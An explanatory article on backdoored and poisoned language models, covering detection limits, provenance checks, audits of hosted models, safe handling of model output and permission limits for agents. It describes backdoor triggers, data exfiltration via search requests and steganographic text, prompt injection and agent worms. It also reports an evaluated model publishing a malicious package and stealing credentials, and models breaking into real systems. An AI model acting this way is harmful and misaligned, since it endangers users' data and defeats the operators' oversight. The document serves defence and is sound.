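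where w was a secret list of 16 weights. In the easy version, w picked out a single position, so the rule only asked whether one secret number was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Half of all possible lists were triggers in both versions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's copies of the rule scored 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both attacker and defender stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but couldn't apply the rule to new inputs. Keeping w secret made no difference, since the defender didn't know it in the easy version either.

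The result holds only if the defender has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, as many as the attacker used. The poisoned examples must also resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate, and the secret rule must affect training only through the examples' labels. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who uses a secret key to compute specially designed training inputs, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gets cryptographic security this way.

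Our company has no triggered invoices, so the result doesn't help it find the backdoor. An attacker can easily use poisoning to plant a long random phrase as the trigger, and the company can't guess it. Kaneko tried to get labelled examples by searching the backdoored model for triggers made of several strings appearing together. When the trigger had one or two strings, these examples worked about as well as correctly labelled ones, but when it had ten, even 10,000 examples were usually too few. The search also started from the exact reply that the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

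The difference between the attackers matters more once the company discovers a fraud. If five false invoices all contain the same phrase, someone will probably notice it and can block it. If they have valid signatures instead, the company would have no practical way to recognize a sixth from its reference number unless it also found the mechanism that checks the signatures.

### Which attackers do the proofs cover?

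| Work | Network | What the attacker must control | Proved or tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | The finished model | Proved for black-box tests, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Random numbers used in training | Proved for white-box tests, if lattice problems (cosine version) or sparse PCA (ReLU version) are hard |
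| Collins and colleagues | Small versions of the cosine network | Random numbers used in training | Tested only |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Random numbers for that layer | Proved, up to a small advantage, even against unlimited computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights in the last layers | Proved against a noisy copy, if sparse PCA is hard |
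| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights near the output | Conjectured and tested |

Every attacker in this table needs more access than they would get by publishing web pages or contributing examples to a public collection. The proofs cover dishonest developers, people who fine-tune or repackage models, and providers who run models for others. The stranger who fine-tuned the company's model belongs to this group, but could also have used ordinary poisoning, which requires no cryptography.

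### Why a hidden backdoor can still be harmless

The proofs are about whether someone can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, but the company's problem is to avoid paying false invoices and running harmful queries. The short program that checks which tables a query reads works just as well however carefully the attacker hid the backdoor. Some methods also try to remove a backdoor's effect without finding it.

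A customer who specifies the whole training process can rule out tampering with the random numbers by supplying them and demanding a mathematical proof that the trainer followed every step. Producing such a proof takes the trainer much more work than the training itself. This approach also doesn't help a company that downloads a finished model or relies on the trainer to decide how to train it.

The company can also leave the attacker less room for a trigger. A signature is hard to forge only if it's long. Suppose the company copies each invoice into a few fixed fields before the model sees it, and a supplier can freely vary only a six-digit reference number. If the attacker can make a trigger for any invoice, at least one of the million possible numbers must activate the backdoor, and a tester could try them all.

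Finally, the proofs assume that the tester has only the model, but the company also has a record of how people use it. Collins and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps adding the same secret vector to different inputs may leave a recurring pattern in the logs. Using signatures avoids that pattern, but the company can still compare the payment requested on a false invoice with its orders and deliveries.

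## What do signatures and provenance records prove about a model?

No test can rule out every backdoor, so the company might instead check where its model came from. Engineers have several tools for this, and each proves only a narrow, precise claim.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. If the hash of the company's download matches the one the stranger published, the company has the same bytes that the stranger hashed, but it learns nothing about what those bytes do. If the hash came from the same web page as the file, an intruder could have replaced both.

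Hashes can also protect training data, but only if somebody computes them before the attacker acts. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies from four countries, describes an attack on large image datasets that are lists of web links. When a listed domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put up different content, and in some cases $60 buys enough of a dataset to poison it. If the curators published a hash of every original item, a developer who downloaded the altered content would see that the hashes didn't match and discard it.

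In the other attack, someone edits Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots. The snapshot's hash will be correct because the false text was there when Wikipedia made the copy. The guidance suggests copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to catch bad ones. Freshly crawled web pages are harder to check because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

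### Signatures

A publisher can go further and put a digital signature on a model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard way of signing models in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes the hashes into a list.
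2. It signs the whole list with the publisher's secret key and stores the result in a separate file.
3. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The signed file list can cover configuration files and tokenizers as well as weights. If someone later added a rule to the chat template, the check would fail, whereas a checksum of the weights alone would still match. The check only covers files that the publisher included, so an adapter that the company downloads separately needs its own signature.

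The user also has to decide whose signature to accept. The standard allows self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name. It also works with Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. With Sigstore, the user must specify the expected identity. The software can then confirm that the files were signed under that identity, but not that its owner is trustworthy.

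In our example, the original developer's signature won't match the fine-tuned weights, because fine-tuning changed them. The stranger can sign the new version, and the check will pass. A successful check rules out tampering only after signing, although Maruseac and colleagues write that it confirms a model as "untampered and authentic". The signature is just as valid if the stranger trained the model on poisoned data. Likewise, a signature from Amazon on the sabotaged release of its coding extension would have been genuine, because Amazon shipped that release.

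Signatures stop a hijacked download service from swapping files unnoticed. Signatures also let users check whether they have a model that was later found to be bad, and who published it. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. If researchers find poisoned examples in a public dataset, a company with a bill of materials for each model can quickly find out which ones used that dataset.

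The list proves only that its author declared these components. The author may leave one out or include a dataset without knowing that someone poisoned it. A signature shows who made the declaration, which makes it easier to hold that person to it. Matsuoka points out that a model's original developer controls its training, evaluation and provenance records, so a dishonest developer could write a clean provenance record for a backdoored model.

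The OMS format has an optional field for extra information, which Maruseac and colleagues planned in 2025 to use for recording training-data sources and the hardware used. In July 2026, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* presented the standard as a chain of custody for datasets and agent workflows as well as models. That would make the declarations easier to trace, but it wouldn't make them more accurate.

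### Hardware attestation

A customer that rents a model can't hash the files because it never holds them, but some processors can provide evidence of what the provider is running. The processor sets aside a protected area, computes a hash of the software loaded into it, and signs that hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

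Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested attestation on an NVIDIA H100 chip running an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The number of tokens produced per second fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one request at a time. They consider attestation the most robust defence against a provider that swaps models, but it requires particular hardware and the provider's cooperation. Somebody must also publish the hashes of both the weights and the serving software, so that the customer knows which ones to expect.

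Attestation proves that certain software ran on a genuine chip, if the chip's protections hold. As Cai and colleagues note, the customer then relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty. The result also depends on which weights the provider loaded, and the chip will protect those weights from tampering even if they contain a backdoor.

### Proofs of training and inference

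Cryptography can give similar evidence without a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer it then sends a proof of the statement

answer = model(committed weights, this request)

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues report that producing such proofs for large language models still takes a lot of extra computation. A proof of training works the same way but connects the weights to a committed dataset and training program.

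Suppose the stranger fine-tuned the invoice screener on examples from a public collection, named the collection in the bill of materials, proved that the training followed the stated program, and signed the files. The company then verified everything and ran the model on an attested server. If somebody had put a few hundred poisoned invoices into the public collection, every check would pass and the model would still approve any invoice with the hidden phrase. In Biba's terms, these tools can show that a model's integrity hasn't fallen since a certain point, but they can't raise it above the level of the training data.

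### Why rebuilding from source is hard

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, the defence against Thompson's compiler, to check that a binary comes from its source code. An independent compiler is used to rebuild the suspect compiler from source. The suspect and rebuilt compilers may contain different machine code, but if the suspect one is faithful to its source, they behave the same way and should produce identical bytes when each compiles that source. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to compromise the independent compiler in the same way.

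The equivalent for a model would be to repeat the training and compare the weights. Few customers have the data or the money, and even those who did would get different weights, because computers round each result, which makes the total depend on the order of additions. If a machine keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Graphics chips add many numbers at once, in an order that can vary, and the differences grow over a long training run.

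Even a finished model's outputs are hard to reproduce exactly. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several hosted versions of two open models, with the software set to pick the most likely token every time. None of the replies exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

More fundamentally, Wheeler's method works because Thompson's source code was clean and only the binary was compromised. A model's training data is part of its source, so if the data is poisoned, an accurate rebuild would reproduce the backdoor. A match would prove that the weights came from the stated data, but somebody would still have to examine that data.

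### What published data makes possible

Some developers do publish their training data, including those of Pythia and OLMo, the research models used in several of the experiments described earlier. An investigator who suspects a phrase can search the data for it and see which pages contain it, then train a small model without those pages to see whether the behaviour disappears.

Published intermediate versions of the weights also help. An auditor could repeat a short stretch of training from one saved version and compare the result with the next, using a fraction of the computation of a full run. Even if the training records are accurate, the repeat won't match exactly, so the auditor has to allow some difference, and a careful attacker might hide a small change within it.

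Our company has an easier option because its model is a fine-tune. It could ask the stranger for the fine-tuning examples, read them, and repeat the fine-tuning itself on the developer's signed original. It could then use the resulting model and wouldn't need to compare weights. A person could read a few thousand invoices, but might miss a clean-label attack, and reading wouldn't reveal traits carried by examples that another model wrote.

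### Is a hosted service running the model it names?

When the provider offers no attestation, the customer can only test the model's replies. A good test has a low false-alarm rate (how often it flags an honest provider) and high power (how often it flags a dishonest one).

Asking a model to identify itself and testing it on standard exams are both poor ways to check which model a provider is running. Cai and colleagues found that models asked to identify themselves give a family name at best, and that a provider can often change the answer with a hidden instruction. Exam scores barely change when a provider compresses the model. A 70-billion-weight Llama scored 78.2% on one exam before compression and 77.8% after compression to 8 bits. A provider could also recognize well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

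Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. The test in effect measures whether replies from different sets are as similar as replies from the same set. With an average of ten replies per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against a range of alterations. In the summer of 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave different replies from Meta's released weights. The providers might have compressed or fine-tuned the models or added watermarks, so a difference doesn't show bad intent.

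Mixing in replies from the original model defeats this test fairly easily. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the replies from a compressed copy and the rest from the original, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt to the service only once, which looks more like ordinary use. It generates 100 replies to the same prompt from the auditor's own copy of the model, scores every reply by how expected its words are, and ranks the service's reply among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test flags the service when the ranks over 100 prompts are so uneven that a service running the same model would produce them less than 5% of the time.

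Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of substituted replies, from none to all. The average was 86% to 90% when the provider had added a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, 39% to 64% for 4-bit compressed copies, and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies. The test also detected fine-tuning after one pass through 500 examples. But they didn't test it against a provider that knew how it worked.

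### Allowing for honest differences

Providers have legitimate reasons to run the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to tolerate these differences while still catching a provider that substitutes only some replies. They score each reply with

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the t-th token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the named model assigns to it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position when the token is sampled from the named model. For a reply from the named model, z is usually near zero. A reply from another model often contains tokens to which the named model assigns low probability, which raises z.

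A provider's settings shift the scores of all the replies together, so the test first finds the single temperature that best centres the scores on zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. The test then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would explain.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that offered a Qwen or Gemma model and that they had classed as honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most were well below 1%. They then mixed in replies from other models to imitate cheating. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. Under the same allowance for honest settings, their adapted versions of the two earlier tests caught none of the 10% mixtures they tried.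 The researchers, who work for a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, ran that comparison themselves.

When part of the longer replies came from a substitute, the previous release of the Qwen model served by its own developer, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. Services that used heavily compressed 4-bit weights also passed the test on short replies.

The test's thresholds show why rare substitution is hard to catch. Depending on the setting, it raised an alarm only when more than five to eight of 200 replies looked unusual. A provider that substituted 1% of replies would substitute only about two of the 200. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points to a related weakness in most existing tests, which fix the number of requests in advance and so don't show an auditor how many are needed to achieve a given error rate. It proposes estimating that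 number first.

### Resellers and closed models

The tests by Zhu and by Mei and colleagues need a local copy of the model, so they don't work for closed models such as GPT-5. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer such models cheaply or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these resellers named in the code behind 187 research papers, and audited three.

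A study of model resellers mainly used fingerprinting, which sends a model specially written questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Of the 24 model offerings tested, 11 failed. The model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of the two charged the official GPT-5 price.

To measure errors, Zhang and colleagues built six services, three honest and three dishonest. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. The corresponding error rates for Gao and colleagues' test were 4.7% and 18.7%. If those rates hold outside the trial, we would expect fewer than one of the 11 failures to be a false alarm. But the dishonest services in the trial imitated substitutions that the researchers had already seen, and a more careful reseller might be harder to catch. The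 results for the three resellers also can't be generalized to the other 14.

A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee normal answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut the computation it uses for reasoning.

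If our company rented its model, these tests would mainly help it detect a provider that cheated to save money. A provider that used an altered model only for one supplier's invoices would pass any test built on general questions. A provider that faithfully ran the named model would also pass, even if that model had a backdoor.

### What governments ask for

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the NSA guidance and encouraged US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance is voluntary. It recommends hashing datasets, having each person who revises the data sign the change, and recording changes in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions.

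The NSA guidance also covers companies like ours, which use a model that somebody else trained. It says they should strongly consider asking for formal certification that the model is free of known compromised data, and should be cautious about any model without such assurances. An honest developer can still certify a model containing poison that nobody has found, because the certification covers only known compromised data. The guidance describes filtering web-scale data as a "best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method.

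Some of the guidance looks weaker now. It recommends adding more clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that clean data hardly dilutes a simple backdoor. The guidance also suggests that abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary changes in its inputs, but a backdoor that a supplier uses twice a year would cause neither kind of change.

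Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components, but it doesn't specify which measures are enough. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A program that screens suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the company would have to negotiate any assurance about its model by contract, which is difficult with a stranger on a public repository.

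## How should software handle output from a model it cannot vouch for?

The company can't expect much assurance from the stranger who fine-tuned its model, but it controls the software that receives the model's output. Text has no effect until a person or a program acts on it, and security engineers call the place where that happens a sink. The company can examine each sink and work out the worst that any text could do there.

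### The same text in different places

A supplier's name such as O'Brien is harmless on a screen. If a program pastes it into a database query between single quotation marks, the apostrophe ends the name early, and the database treats the remaining letters as part of the command. Angle brackets are ordinary punctuation in a plain-text report, but on a web page they mark formatting and scripts, and the reader's browser may run the scripts. On a command line, a semicolon ends one command and starts another. Output sent to a payment system can do harm without special characters, because any valid account number can receive money.

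| Sink | What harmful text could do | What the receiving program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text screen | Mislead the reader | Show the original figures beside the text |
| Web page or chat window | Run a script, or load an image whose address carries private data to an outsider | Encode markup and block automatic loading from outside addresses |
| Terminal | Use control codes to hide or overwrite what the user sees | Remove control codes |
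| Database | Change, delete or reveal records | Restrict the form of queries and the rights of the account |
| Command line | Run any program that the account can run | Call one fixed program and pass the text as a separate argument |
| File path | Reach a file outside the intended folder | Choose the file from a list |
| Package installer | Install an attacker's code | Accept only approved packages and versions |
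| Payment system | Pay the wrong account | Take the account number from the supplier's record |
| Agent's memory | Leave an instruction for a later session | Store fixed fields and record where each came from |

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community that publishes security guidance for programmers. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the problem as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. Its first recommendation is to “[t]reat the model as any other user” and validate its responses before they reach backend functions. It also recommends encoding output for its destination, since the encoding that protects a web page does not protect a database.

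OWASP reasons that anyone who writes a prompt can influence the output, so a program that acts on the output gives that person indirect access to its functions. A backdoor gives the same access to anyone who knows the trigger. The recommended checks work in both cases because they examine the output itself, regardless of who influenced it.

Most faults in how software handles model output are older than language models. A web page that runs a script written by a model, for example, has much the same fault as one that runs a script from a stranger's comment. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for improper validation of generative AI output, *CWE-1426*, but MITRE asks analysts to check that a better-known weakness isn't the real cause.

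Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's latest list of LLM risks, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by the security vendor Invicti. The entry now also covers terminals and software that automatically fetches links in a model's output. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents counted for the rest. Invicti attributes the fall to the growing urgency of other risks. Excessive agency, which means letting a model do more than its task requires, rose from sixth to third.

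### A database query, step by step

Suppose an employee asks how much the company paid Larkfield Paper from July to September 2026. The model proposes this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM payments
WHERE supplier = 'Larkfield Paper'
  AND paid_on >= '2026-07-01' AND paid_on < '2026-10-01'
```

A program between the model and the database can handle it as follows:

1. It parses the text, breaking it into its grammatical parts, and rejects anything that doesn't parse or contains more than one statement. This stops a second command hidden behind a semicolon.
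2. It compares the parts with a fixed form, which allows one SELECT statement, two named tables, certain columns and a few functions such as SUM. This stops deletions, changes and any query that reads the payroll table. It also stops calls to the functions that some databases provide for reading files or contacting other machines.
3. It takes out the three values, checks that they are a known supplier and two dates, and puts placeholders in their place. The database receives the query and the values separately, so an apostrophe in a name can't turn into part of a command.
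4. It runs the query under a database account that can only read, and only the records that this employee may see. If an earlier check has a bug, the database itself still refuses to change anything or to reveal other records.
5. It limits the running time, the number of rows and the number of queries per day. This stops a query from tying up the server and slows down bulk copying.
6. It logs the employee's request, the model's text, the query that ran and the number of rows returned. Logging doesn't stop anything, but it lets an investigator find out later what happened.

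The fixed form lists what is allowed, because a list of forbidden commands would have to include every dangerous one. The program should also write a new query from the parsed parts instead of forwarding the model's text, because two parsers can interpret the same text differently. For example, some databases run commands inside a special kind of comment that another parser would skip.

Binding values as parameters, the third step, is the best-known protection, and OWASP recommends it for all database operations that involve a model's output. It works well when a programmer has fixed the query's wording and the model supplies only the values. When the model writes the whole query, binding is not enough, because a command to delete a table has no values to bind. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it without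 checking it. The fixed form would rule out that query, and the read-only account would lack permission to run it.

The employee's login has to determine which records a query can return. If the query itself set that limit, a compromised model could retrieve someone else's records. For an employee in the northern office, the database would add a condition restricting every query to that office, whatever the model wrote. Without that condition, the employee could obtain records through the model that the company doesn't let them open directly. Programmers call this the confused-deputy problem, where a program with broad access rights uses them on behalf of someone with fewer rights.

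The caps need to limit the total number of rows returned across many queries. At 100 rows per query and 50 queries a day, copying a table of 200,000 records would take at least 40 days. If only the rows per query were capped, a program could copy the whole table in an afternoon.

### A valid query that answers the wrong question

Suppose Larkfield Paper received four payments in those months, of 8,200, 9,400, 7,900 and 46,000 euros, and that the model has a backdoor that protects Larkfield. It adds one condition to the query:

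```sql
AND amount < 10000
```

The query still has the permitted form, since it reads a permitted table, changes nothing and returns one number. But the employee sees a total of 25,500 euros when the correct figure is 71,500. Every step has worked as designed, but the steps check only what the query may do, so they can't catch a query that doesn't match what the employee asked.

The company can reduce this harm by narrowing the model's choice further. Programmers could prepare twenty or so questions, such as "total paid to a supplier between two dates", and have the model pick one and fill in the blanks. The program would then display the completed question, in the programmers' wording, above a figure taken straight from the database. A compromised model could no longer add a hidden condition on the amount. It could still pick the wrong supplier or dates, but the employee would see them.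 But employees could ask only the questions that the programmers had foreseen.

Displaying the figure directly also matters with free-form queries. If the program returns the database's result to the model to put into a sentence, the model can change the number even when the query was correct.

### Generated code and invented packages

The company can't treat generated code in the same way, because no fixed form covers every useful program. It can instead run the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network connections and computing resources a program can use. A suitable sandbox for testing would have no network access, passwords or real customer records, and the company would delete it after each run.

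A sandbox protects the machine only while the model's code runs inside it. Once a programmer moves the code to the live system, it has whatever rights that system gives it, whether or not it is correct. The live version therefore needs an account with few rights.

Generated code often begins by installing software packages that other people have published. OWASP warns that a model may invent a package name and that developers may then download malware. An attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same plausible name can register it and wait for developers to install the package. An attacker who has compromised a model can instead make it recommend an existing package that the attacker controls. Checking that a package exists therefore doesn't protect against either attack.

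Matsuoka describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. A cybersecurity evaluation included fictional instructions for developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model under test created a malicious package with that name and published it on the real public registry. In the roughly one hour it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. On a security company's scanner, the package's hidden code stole credentials, which the model then used to get further into the company's systems. The model had no known backdoor and was pursuing its assigned task.

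A company can avoid most of the risk of installing a malicious package suggested by a model if its installer fetches packages only from an internal list, with a fixed version and hash for each. If the model proposes a name that isn't on the list, the installation fails and a programmer decides whether to add it. Maintaining the list takes some work, and it doesn't protect the company if an approved package was malicious all along.

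### Who decides what is allowed?

In each of these cases, a program other than the model decides whether an action goes ahead. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the general rule that the systems receiving requests should authorize them, instead of relying on a language model to decide what is allowed. It also calls for complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every request against its policy, even if it has approved similar ones before. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* likewise tells programmers to give backend services their own authentication, authorization and input validation.

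A sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never read the payroll table", doesn't meet this standard because the model has to interpret and obey it. In the evaluations Anthropic reviewed, the prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. In six of 141,006 runs, models broke into real organizations' systems.

Matsuoka also reports an experiment that compared written warnings with a sandbox as defenses against AgentWorm, a test attack on the widely used agent framework OpenClaw. In the attack, one message led an agent to save malicious instructions in its startup file and pass them to other agents. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agent in a disposable sandbox, which kept it from writing to the real startup file, reduced complete infections to zero in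 the cases tested. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers could examine had the sandbox switched on.

Those agents used models that nobody had tampered with. Written warnings would probably be even less effective with a compromised model, since Paxton-Fear's fine-tuned model had learned to ignore an instruction about coding style. The sandbox would restrict a compromised model's file access just as well, because the operating system enforces that limit regardless of what the model outputs.

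In the AgentWorm tests, filters that blocked the immediate harmful command sometimes left the saved instructions in place, and the agent could still pass them on. Those instructions could become harmful if someone later gave the agent more permissions. The company should review what an agent has stored before giving it more permissions.

### An attack on Datadog's repositories

In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe an attack in which permissions limited the damage. They work for Datadog, a monitoring and security company that publishes much of its software as open source. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, targeted nine public repositories belonging to six organizations. It attacked the automated jobs that run when someone proposes a change or reports a problem.

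One of Datadog's jobs had an ordinary sink fault: it pasted the names of changed files into a command-line script. The attacker proposed a change that included a file with a command in its name. The first attempt failed, but the command in a second attempt ran on Datadog's system 18 minutes later.

The job had permission to write to the repository, and the attacker used that permission to add a new branch and a harmless commit. The job could not alter the main branch or the tags that mark releases, because Datadog's organization-wide rules blocked both. Another setting prevented automated jobs from creating or approving proposed changes. Hamsen and colleagues report that no critical secrets were at risk, and Datadog merged a fix the same day.

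A victim without such limits could lose much more. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the same campaign stole an access token with write permissions from one of the most popular repositories on GitHub.

About two hours after the first attempt, hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection on another Datadog repository, where a job used Anthropic's Claude to assign incoming reports to teams. Two reports contained hidden instructions to label every open issue and to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude identified both as attacks and continued its task. Datadog concluded that even a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

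A company that doubts its model can learn more from Datadog's permissions than from Claude's refusal. The refusal shows that a model can sometimes act as a defence, but that doesn't help if the model itself is compromised. Even an uncompromised model is an unreliable defence. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6.

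They also publish a sample job that treats the model's output as untrusted. The model reads the title of a proposed change and writes one category to a file. The next step accepts only "new-feature", "bug-fix" or "documentation", and stops with an error on anything else. The model can read one file and write one other. The job provides the token for changing labels only in a later step, which doesn't run the model. A compromised model could still choose the wrong label from these three, but it couldn't use this output to run a command.

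Datadog was reporting on its own defences, and the attacker announced itself with emojis and made only a harmless commit. A quieter attacker might have found a gap that this one missed. The sequence of failures is still informative, because file names were not checked, so the attacker's code ran, and the limits on the job's permissions then determined how much harm followed.

### What does a compromised model need to steal data?

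Matsuoka sets out five conditions for a compromised model to steal data. All of them must hold:

secret ∧ trigger ∧ authority ∧ way out ∧ receiver

For an attacker to steal a secret through a compromised model, the model must have access to the secret, something must activate the hidden behaviour, and the model must be able to propose or carry out an action. There must also be a permitted route out of the system, and someone outside who can receive and decode the data. Removing any one of these five conditions prevents the theft.

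The company doesn't know the trigger and can't control the receiver, but it can keep secrets out of a job, withhold tools the job doesn't need, and block outgoing connections. The invoice screener needs an invoice and the matching order, but not the whole supplier database or a web browser.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built an attack called Back-Reveal that satisfies all five conditions. A few ordinary terms make an agent send details from its memory to the attacker's server, in the address of a web request that looks like an ordinary search. In their threat model, which closely resembles the company's situation, a stranger fine-tunes an open-weight model for a specialist field and publishes it, and someone downloads it and gives it a memory and a search tool.

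The backdoored models scored only 0.9% lower than the originals on a standard conversation test. A single trigger word set off the behaviour by accident in about 1% of ordinary requests, while five-word combinations did so in 0.1% and still worked 98% to 99% of the time when they were meant to. Zhang and Pei used invented user profiles and ran the tools in a sandbox, so no real data leaked.

They then tested whether common defences would interfere. Many agents rank search results by relevance and pass them through a filter that looks for injected instructions. The attacker's server returned three kinds of reply:

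| Reply from the attacker's server | Passed ranking | Also passed NeMo Guardrails | Also passed LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Relevant information plus an open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| The same request disguised as factual remarks | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters caught many of the crude replies, but they examined incoming text, after the data had already gone out in the request. The disguised replies let the attacker continue the conversation, for example by mentioning that network speed varies by region so that the model asks the user where they live. The server can also include the trigger words in its replies, which keeps the backdoor active even if the user never types them again.

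Zhang and Pei estimate that five such exchanges would reveal about 7.8 of the ten fields in a user's profile. They calculated this from the success rates of single exchanges, assuming the user answers every question, and they call it an upper bound.

The attack fails if the search tool can contact only a short list of approved addresses, because the attacker's server won't be on it. Zhang and Pei recommend such a list, along with limits on how much data a request can carry and a rule that no single process may both read private memory and contact arbitrary addresses. They didn't test these measures. The address list works only if none of the approved sites lets strangers see what the model sends. If the list includes a public code repository or a shared document service, the attacker could collect the data there.

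Blocking network connections doesn't prevent every leak, either. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which compromised models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secret 87% of the time from one text, and more than 97% by combining three. A 16-digit card number is about 54 bits, so it would fit in two texts. If the company sends the model's summaries to suppliers, they could carry card numbers out even if the model has no network connection. The surest protection is to keep card numbers away from the model that writes the summaries.

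### Which single controls stop every route?

Theft is one kind of harm, and Matsuoka analyses another in more detail. He considers an attack in which many agents contain the same hidden rule, and a signal makes them delete everything they can reach, backups included. Six conditions must hold on every route to that outcome:

- a malicious rule is present (I);
- it survives until the attacker needs it (D);
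- something activates it (T);
- the agent has the authority to act (A);
- something valuable is within its reach (W);
- detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage (U).

The attack also has to reach many agents, and there are three ways to do this. A common download can carry the rule (R_I) and a later broadcast can activate it (R_T). An attacker can plant the rule in agents after release, for instance through shared memory (R_S), and then broadcast the trigger. Or infected agents can pass the rule on to others (R_P). Writing ∨ for "or", the whole attack requires

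I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P]

A cut set is a set of controls that makes this expression false. All the routes require the first six conditions, so removing any one of those is enough. The conditions in the square brackets are alternatives, so a defender has to remove several together. One minimal option is to block both broadcasts and spread between agents, because blocking broadcasts alone still lets agents infect one another. The only other minimal option is to stop compromised downloads, planting after release and spread between agents. Scanning downloaded models alone leaves two routes open.

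The six single cuts differ in practice, although the algebra treats them as equals. Removing the rule, its persistence or its trigger depends on evidence about models and data, which the detection experiments suggest may be incomplete. Matsuoka points out that authority, reach and recovery allow deterministic controls, such as a database account without permission to delete, or backups that the agent's credentials can't touch. These controls work only if something outside the model enforces them on every action, so a list of permissions that the model is supposed to read and respect is not enough.

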